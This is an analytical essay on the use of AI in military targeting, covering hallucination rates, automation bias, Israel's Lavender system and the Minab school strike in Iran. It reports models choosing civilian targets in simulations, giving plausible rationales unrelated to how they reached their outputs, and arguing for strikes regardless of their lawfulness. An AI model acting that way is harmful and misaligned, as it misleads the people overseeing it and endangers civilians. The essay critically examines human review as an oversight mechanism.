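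*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested publicly available models in simulated conflicts and found that every one selected some civilian targets. The choice of model affected the legal and moral risk more than the region of the conflict did. These selections were failures of judgement and not necessarily hallucinations, since a model can describe a school correctly and still propose bombing it.

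These percentages show that an error rate of a few per cent per statement would not be unusual. None of them is an error rate for Maven, which works with classified documents and may have its own checks.

### Small error rates across many summaries

Suppose a target summary contains five statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five are right is

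0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904.

Of every 1,000 summaries, 96 would then contain at least one error. The first day of the war with Iran would have required about 1,000 summaries, at one per target. Longer summaries are more likely to contain an error.

| Chance that each statement is right | Flawed summaries per 1,000, with 5 statements each | Flawed summaries per 1,000, with 20 statements each |
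|---|---|---|
| 95% | 226 | 642 |
| 98% | 96 | 332 |
| 99% | 49 | 182 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 20 |

Ninety-six flawed summaries could lead to fewer than 96 unlawful strikes, because a wrong date may make no difference, the target may be lawful despite the error, or an analyst may notice the mistake.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the model has confused Abu Samir with Samir Nasser, its statements about the man's address, car and movements may all be wrong for the same reason. In 1,000 summaries with five statements each, a 2% error rate means 100 false statements. If these came in groups of five, only 20 summaries would be affected, but every statement in them would be false. An analyst might even take the five false statements in a summary as confirming one another.

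Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers. This happens because the model's earlier answers are part of its input for later ones. An officer who asks follow-up questions about a target may therefore get the same mistake again.

A model can also average 98% accuracy while being much less accurate on the statement that matters most. If four statements in each summary are right 99.9% of the time and the fifth, about the person's identity, is right 90% of the time, the average is still about 98%. Roughly 104 summaries in 1,000 would contain an error, and 100 of those would identify the wrong person.

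Mistakes can also cluster across summaries. A model that misreads an abbreviation may misread it in every file that contains it, so there might be no flawed summaries one day and several hundred the next.

### Reasoning that operators cannot see

The Google and OpenAI employees who supported Anthropic in court also warned that operators often cannot see a model's reasoning. A language model produces each word through billions of calculations, and an analyst cannot read them to find out why it linked a phone to a garage. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but the software may hide these steps, and they are also generated text that can contain errors.

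A language model's written reasoning is most useful when a reader can check each step. Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. A reasoning model from the same company spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one, and anyone can verify those steps. But if a model writes that two men are "probably the same person", the reader can check this only by going back to the records.

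The reason a language model gives for a result may also have had nothing to do with it. Suppose one program ranks the garage first and an officer asks the language model why. If the model has no access to the ranking program's calculations, it can only put together a plausible reason from the file. The alleged use of models to draft legal grounds has a similar weakness, because a model asked to justify a strike will tend to argue for it, whether or not the strike is lawful.

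More reasoning does not always make answers more accurate. On the legal questions in Fan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at the low, medium and high settings, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Its answers at the high setting would therefore have looked better researched without being more reliable. The test measured only the answers, so it can't show whether the models' written reasoning matched the calculations that produced those answers.

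### Retrieval, citations and second opinions

The most obvious remedy for hallucination is to have the model search for relevant documents before it answers. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on research questions from 84.0% to 29.6%, though on programming tasks the rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Targeting software would search classified databases instead of the web. A search cannot help if nobody has reported on a building, or if the latest report is ten years old.

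Citations let an analyst trace a statement to its source, but a real source may not support the statement. With web search, 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions had a faulty reference, while 29.5% contained details that the source did not support. An analyst who only confirmed that the cited source existed would have missed most of these errors.

Checking statements against their sources takes time. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims against academic papers. At that pace, checking 5,000 statements in 1,000 target summaries would take more than 400 hours. Checking intelligence reports could be faster, because they are often shorter than academic papers and software could display the relevant passage beside each statement. Analysts could also concentrate on the few statements that the decision depends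 on, such as the person's identity and the building's current use.

A model that abstains when uncertain would leave fewer errors to find, and Gemini 4's low hallucination rate suggests that developers can train for this. Whether they do depends partly on what buyers reward. A military that chose its model by how many questions it answered per minute would recreate the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Armed forces could apply the same rule to target summaries.

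Cross-checking is another option. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, compare its two answers, and decline to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of correct answers.

The method works well against random guesses, because a model that makes up a birthday will rarely make up the same one twice. It works much less well against a mistake the model makes every time, such as confusing two men with similar names. A second model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes.

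If a checker caught 80% of the false statements in the earlier example, regardless of their type, the error rate per statement would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and the number of flawed summaries would fall from 96 to about 20 in every 1,000. But if both models confused the two men, the check would miss the most dangerous error and make it look confirmed.

Checkers make errors too. When Fan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether sources supported the claims, it agreed with the human verdict 87.9% of the time, close to the 92.5% agreement between the two human checkers.

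### Human analysts make mistakes too

The disagreement between those two human checkers shows that careful people can read the same source differently. Analysts also drop caveats, confuse names and copy old errors into new reports. In 2016, US forces mistook villagers' houses near Tokhar for Islamic State positions without any language model being involved. If hurried analysts made an error in 15% of their summaries, a model that made one in 10% would be an improvement. To compare them fairly, researchers would give analysts and models the same files, then have reviewers count the errors without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each summary.

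Analysts also cannot review everything. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before software like Maven's existed, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A model that reads files nobody would otherwise have opened might find the one that rules out an attack. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, though it is unclear whether a language model played any part in that strike.

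Hallucinations do less harm when the model's job is to look for reasons not to strike. Suppose it searches every available file for signs that civilians use a garage. If it invents such a sign, an analyst may waste an hour and a lawful attack may be delayed, whereas an invented sign of weapons could get a mechanic there killed. This advantage disappears if planners treat a search that finds nothing as proof that no civilians are there, because the model may have overlooked the relevant file, or nobody may have written one.

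## Does human approval of each target catch the machine's errors?

Admiral Cooper's assurance that people will always make the final decision protects civilians only if those people notice when the software is wrong and stop the strike. If software proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then

wrongly approved targets = N × e × (1 − c).

Requiring a person to approve every target doesn't determine how many errors get through. If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors approve 10 wrong targets, while reviewers who catch 10% approve 90.

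### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the software has confused the mechanic Samir Nasser with the arms buyer Abu Samir and proposes an attack on the mechanic's garage. An officer who sees only the software's summary has nothing to check it against. She needs evidence that could reveal the mistake, such as information from an informant who knows the mechanic. Tracking his phone to the garage wouldn't help, because he works there whether or not he is the arms buyer.

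To catch the machine's errors, the person approving a target needs time to examine the evidence and the authority to refuse. Her refusal has to stop the strike, and it must not damage her career when her superiors want more targets. She also needs to learn how her earlier decisions turned out. If nobody tells her that the last three men she approved were civilians, she cannot know how far to trust the next recommendation. Such feedback is scarce in war because armies seldom investigate at the site of a strike.

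### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, as when an officer approves the attack on the garage. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as when the officer overlooks a family next door because the software flagged no civilians.

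During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and identification went wrong, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

The opposite error, undue distrust, is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress. Training reviewers to distrust machines can therefore also lead to civilian deaths.

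More accurate software may also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 99 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### The aircraft experiments

An experiment that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024 involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some of the aircraft's features hidden.

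In most rounds, participants then received a second opinion, which they could accept or ignore. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the probability of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI until they learn more about its limits.

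These differences are modest, and few participants had much expertise. Only 25 answered both of the experiment's questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues separated good changes from bad ones. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

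Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust. That conclusion is less well supported, because the 516 cadet rounds they analysed are close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The 44.4% may therefore include many cadets who kept a right answer because the AI agreed with them.

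The cadets' resistance to bad advice is encouraging, but they worked under favourable conditions. They gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and about half of the advice was wrong, so they had good reason to stay alert. They also worked without anyone demanding more targets. The experiment could not measure errors of omission.

People have done much worse in other experiments. The Tech Justice Law Project's brief in the Anthropic case cites a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated recommendations that they could have checked. Because results vary this much, an army cannot assume that its reviewers will perform like the cadets. It has to test them on the system they will use and at the pace they will have to work.

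### How Lavender scored people

The most detailed public account of target review in wartime comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for +972 and its partner Local Call, describes an Israeli system of that name. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of people the army had already identified as members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

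In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that the system raised a person's score for factors such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing address or phone number. Frequent moves might help identify a man in hiding in peacetime, but they are much weaker evidence in a war that drives most families from their homes. One of Abraham's sources made a similar point about phones, saying that people in Gaza lost them or gave them away all the time.

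The training data was also flawed. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the data. Training on those records would lead a model to associate the way civil defence workers communicate with militants.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Based on this sample, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people Lavender selected, about 3,700 were not militants.

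The true number could be quite different. The senior officer Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the share of errors should rise above 10%. The sample also tested affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. The law protects a civilian employee of a Hamas-run ministry who takes no direct part in the fighting. On the other hand, the army did not attack everyone on the list.

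### Twenty seconds per target

The officers said the only required identity check for junior militants was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often listening to a voice, and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate review of expected civilian harm was still supposed to follow.

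Checking that a target is male can catch only one sort of error, a woman marked by mistake. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, 10 of them wrongly, and two of those 10 are women. The officer removes the two women and approves the eight wrongly marked men. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. In those cases, a male voice on the phone would make the wrong target seem correct.

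Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted officers when the men entered their family homes. The air force then bombed the houses, usually at night. Three of the sources said the air force used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save more expensive bombs.

The army also set in advance a limit on how many civilians a strike could kill. Two sources put it at 15 or 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks. B. said it fell to five after the first week and later rose again. To kill a battalion or brigade commander, the army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths. These were upper limits, so multiplying them by the number of strikes would not give the number of deaths. But when the man with the phone was the militant's brother, the strike had no military advantage to justify even one civilian death.

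Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and a grieving analyst may well be a poor judge. Another said that a junior militant was not worth an investigator's time. These arguments might justify using Lavender to decide whose file to review first, but they do not justify skipping the review.

If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias explains only part of what happened, because they knew the software was often wrong and had orders to act on it anyway. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not change such orders.

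### The army's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was a militant. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. It also said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

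The denial that the army tries to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by one of its own officers. In footage obtained by Abraham, the head of data science and AI in the intelligence unit 8200 described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions.

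The Washington Post's sources supported much of the +972 account but described more varied reviews. Three people familiar with Lavender confirmed that it scored people. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a system that mainly proposes buildings and other sites. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times they only had to confirm that the target was male.

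Citing the Post, Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". The Post's findings only partly support this. Its range of three minutes to five hours conflicts with B.'s 20 seconds as a general rule, but its account of the male-only check matches his. Practice probably differed between units and changed over time. Neither investigation established how many strikes followed a cursory check.

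The Post also found that senior commanders could not tell from intelligence reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to treat Lavender's output with caution would not have known when to do so. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate.

Outside assessments have mostly been critical. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that the army seemed to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems. In September 2026 the German news site Netzpolitik interviewed Taylor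 Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender violates humanitarian law. The interview's title, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, attributes the harm more to the design than to individual operators.

Ben Daniel (2026) puts more weight on political pressure in another +972 article, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published on 30 November 2026. Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. According to a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Agency (2026), the article reports that the chief of staff told the cabinet after 48 hours that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000 and said he did not care about targets. If this is true, an analyst who refused a doubtful target would have been going against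 the prime minister's wishes.

### The arithmetic of speed

If a careful review takes 20 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 333 hours. At 20 seconds per target, it takes under six hours.

| Time per target | Hours of review for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish in one day, working 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 |
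| 5 hours | 5,000 | 625 |

Forty-two trained reviewers are not many for a large army. By 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, the Israeli military said that the Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. Reviewing roughly 450 targets a day for 20 minutes each would have taken 19 people working eight-hour days. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. They had other work, and not all of them could have judged a target, but the rate of bombing does not seem to have forced anyone, by itself, to decide in 20 seconds.

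Lavender's list of 37,000 people was more work to review. At 20 minutes per person, even 42 reviewers would need more than five weeks, and by then much of the early information would be out of date. An army that wants to attack everyone on such a list at once has to cut the checks or hire many more analysts, unless it shortens the list.

Reviewers also have less time for each target when an army uses AI to save staff. Kahn and colleagues note that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the targeting performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. If those 20 people each spent eight hours reviewing targets, and had 1,000 to review that day, each target would get 9.6 minutes of one person's time.

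Hiring more reviewers lets an army check more targets but does not make each check faster. A mobile rocket launcher may drive away during a 20-minute review, while a house or a weapons store will still be there, though the people inside may have changed. The need for speed is therefore a better excuse for a hasty decision about a launcher than about a family home.

### Is a ban on full autonomy enough?

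Rights organisations filed a brief in Anthropic's case against the US government in June 2026, arguing that the dispute over full autonomy leaves out a danger that already exists. In their press release, Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026), they wrote that a ban on full autonomy "does not go far enough". They supported neither side and asked the judge to remind both that the laws of war bind them.

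The groups begin with the volume of data, noting that a single terabyte can hold the text of about a million books. If officers stop to check the basis for a recommendation, they lose the speed the military bought the system for. The groups conclude that AI is faster only if an army in effect decides to skip the assessments the law requires.

A ban limited to full autonomy would not have covered Lavender. An officer approved each target, so even the 20-second procedure had a human in the loop under the US definitions. A contract or treaty that requires only human approval would permit that procedure.

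Careful checks need not cancel the gain in speed, however. A former Israeli officer told the Post that image-recognition software cut a week's search for buried rocket launchers to 30 minutes. If an analyst then spent five hours verifying the result, the work would still take less than a day. She would not have to read everything the software searched, because most of the data has no bearing on the particular target. She would need only the few records the identification depends on and some evidence from other sources. The groups' argument is stronger against a system that produces a score from hundreds of weak clues, because no short list of records could confirm or refute the score.

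### Designing a review that works

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) urges armed forces, in their own interest, to write rules against over-reliance on AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review which found that the most effective designs for reducing over-reliance make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

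Requiring separate sources, as Israel's two-source rule did, can force an independent check. Suppose that any one source would wrongly confirm 20% of false targets. Requiring two sources would then let through 4% if they fail independently, but still 20% if both reports come from the same informant.

The second source also has to be able to reveal the likely mistake. The Post reported that soldiers compared live photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members. This check could reveal that a militant's phone had passed to his brother, but not whether the man in the picture was still an active member, which some of the soldiers worried about.

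Reviewers could also record their own verdict before they see the machine's, as the cadets did. This prevents them from anchoring on its score, but working through the evidence from the beginning takes much longer. And if an analyst receives only files on people Lavender flagged, she already knows its verdict. Mixing in files on people it did not flag would remove that clue.

Showing the system's uncertainty affects behaviour, but it helps only if the stated confidence is well calibrated. Recognisers tend to become overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians barely reacted to the difference. The advice was equally likely to be right under either description, so the cadets who trusted the well-tested adviser more gained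 nothing by it.

A minimum review time or a daily cap on approvals would prevent 20-second decisions, but some lawful targets would escape, and missile defence would need an exemption. An officer could also wait out a 20-minute minimum and then approve the target without reviewing it. A cap is harder to evade, and it gives commanders a reason to use their limited approvals on targets that matter. C., one of Abraham's sources, said that when one attack fell through, officers moved on because "you have another 36,000 waiting".

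A rule requiring written reasons would let lawyers and investigators see what an officer knew at the time. It could also require the officer to name at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the software. But under pressure, people paste in standard phrases, and a language model can write a fluent paragraph for every strike. The records would then give the false appearance of careful decisions that Ben Daniel describes.

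An army could test whether its reviewers catch errors by inserting invented files on civilians into the queue, with a safeguard to stop any strike on them, and counting how many the reviewers reject. This would measure c, the share of errors caught, at the pace and under the pressure of actual operations. It would also give reviewers feedback they seldom get in war. If they approved 95 of 100 planted files, commanders would know that the review was catching almost nothing, even if every file contained a page of reasons.

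## What do the strikes in Iran and Ukraine show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Military records still listed the building as part of a naval base, and officers who were using AI to prepare targets missed the mistake. In two attacks in Ukraine, drones that no operator controlled after launch killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

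### A school with a military label

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and the school's building was part of the navy's compound until some time between 2013 and 2016. Its new use was visible in satellite images. The New York Times (2026) found that they showed the nearby watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt in its yard. Airwars (2026) recounts that Reuters found coloured walls in images from as early as 2018, and dozens of photographs of the pupils online.

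The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US armed forces develop targets, still labelled the building as military in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to set coordinates for the strike. Intelligence officers should check old data against newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times in March that investigators did not yet know who had failed to verify the data.

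The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

A source gave CNN a different account of what may be the same episode. The source, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that another surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that this information did not get into the database. If the tool spotted the new walls by itself, automated detection worked in Minab, and the failure was that nobody passed the result on.

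The main database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. In a 2015 manual, the Joint Chiefs asked for images less than 90 days old. But even a 2019 image should have shown the painted walls, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked closely at the image or somebody misread it.

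### The attack and the death toll

Saturday is a school day in Iran, and lessons were under way when the war began. The school decided to close and called parents to collect their children. Many of the bereaved parents said that half an hour or less passed between the first notice and the strike.

Accounts of the attack differ on details that matter for the inquiry. The provincial governor said it happened at about 10:45, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while an injured teacher remembered it happening at about 11:16. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three missiles, while a UN fact-finding mission counts two.

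The teacher said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor's account implies a longer gap, because he said the principal moved pupils into the prayer room and phoned their parents before the second missile hit that room. Nobody could have studied the damage and called off the next missile in under a minute, but somebody might have if the gap was longer. The military's launch records and impact times would show which account is right and whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes.

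Hours after the strike, Iranian state media put the death toll at 40, according to Airwars. By the second week of March, reports put it at 165 to 175, higher than most later counts. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% of the bodies were at first unidentifiable. UN News (2026) reported in March that the UN mission put the toll at more than 168 people, most of them girls. In April, Minab's prosecutor cut the official figure from 168 to 156, and listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils. His total also included 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

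| Source | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, 2026 | 157 to 168 | 123 |

The Airwars count is the easiest to check because the group published the names of all 157 people in its minimum figure. All the children were 13 or younger. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the upper figure at 168 and the number of injured at 95 to 111.

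The missiles seem to have hit their intended targets. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor the attack on the base explained the damage. This does not mean that anyone set out to attack a school, since planners could have aimed at the building while being wrong about what it was.

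### What Maven did in Iran

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a March speech that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike, and generated plans that included the direction of attack and the munitions. "Supported" covers several kinds of work, so Maven may have proposed the target in some strikes and only the unit to attack it in others.

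In March, US officials told The New York Times that investigators looking into the Minab strike had considered whether AI models or other software were to blame. They thought new technology was an unlikely cause and a common human error was more probable. Albergotti reached the same view a week later from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance, and had probably come from a list the US had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the attack. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it was unclear whether they did.

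In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on accounts from people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the old military label was still in the records, and Maven then listed the school among its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

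*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, gives a fuller version of the Bloomberg report. Some staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it didn't. The headline overstates AI's role, since the article lists AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, time pressure and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

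These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The March sources mainly explained the origin of the false label, which people had created and failed to update. The September sources also explained why it was still in place at launch. A target could have been on a human-made list for years before Maven selected it for the first day. The two sets of sources disagree about how much the software mattered, and the later ones probably knew more because the inquiry had gone further. But all of them spoke anonymously, and anyone who works on a failed operation has reasons to prefer one explanation to another.

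Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The update suggests that an automatic check was feasible, though it does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

### An old label or a failing model?

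Minab is weak evidence for the argument about distribution shift. According to the reports, staff and software relied on a label that had been correct in 2013 and that nobody had changed since. Distribution shift would have been the cause only if an image recogniser had examined a picture of the school and wrongly classified it as a military building.

The two problems have different remedies. Engineers can reduce the effects of distribution shift by training on new images. But even a perfect recogniser would not have saved the school unless someone had run it on a recent image and sent the result to the target database, so Maven's low accuracy in snow has no clear bearing on what happened in Minab. An old database needs a date on every label, links to the other databases, and a rule that blocks a strike until someone has checked any label older than a set limit.

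There is also no evidence of hallucination. The false label existed before any language model could have read it, so if Claude summarised the file, it may have repeated the label as written. The prompts and outputs stored in the system would show whether a model added anything, such as a claim that recent images had confirmed the building's military use.

If anyone estimated civilian harm, the estimate was almost certainly far too low, but only because the building was falsely labelled as military. The US worksheet excludes people inside a supposedly military building from the count. Just Security points out that if officers really believed the building was an empty military facility, the attack could have looked proportionate to them. The worksheet for this strike would show whether anyone made an estimate and what they assumed the building was used for.

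The evidence best supports the explanation that review failed. The 2019 note, the requirement to check old data against new imagery, and the final look at the target list each gave people a chance to find the school. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

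If staff assumed the file was sound because Maven gave no warning, they also showed automation bias, in this case an error of omission. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of poor review because it rests on anonymous accounts of what people expected the software to do. It is also unclear what warnings Maven could have given. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, writes in the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. Maven's settings on 28 February would show whether staff had this function and had turned it on. A log of what each user opened, and for how long, would show whether anyone looked at more than the recommendation.

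### Speed, staff cuts and the case for more AI

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, they had received the order for a large assault only in the last days of February, and Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. This speed multiplies errors already in a database. If one entry in 500 is out of date, a list of 100 targets has about an 18% chance of containing an outdated entry, while a list of 1,000 contains two on average. Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the Minab strike and that AI can produce bad results with unprecedented speed and scale.

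However, haste explains the Minab strike less well than it would explain an attack on a mobile launcher, because the school could not move and the analyst's note was seven years old. US forces have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was actually the Chinese embassy, and the resulting air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as staff in 2026 reportedly assumed that Maven would flag problems.

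Staff cuts removed another possible check. According to Erfan, defense secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, also reports cuts of up to 90% in oversight offices. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike. One person checking 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each. Ten people would have nearly five minutes for each, enough to look up an address on a public map. Their job was to find places like the school, though they might still have missed it.

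Software could have made the same search. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. But staff who expect an automatic warning may stop checking for themselves, and some schools do not appear on any public map.

By all these accounts, people prepared the Minab target and could have rejected it, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the procedure used there, just as it would not have covered the Lavender procedure.

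### Mistake or war crime?

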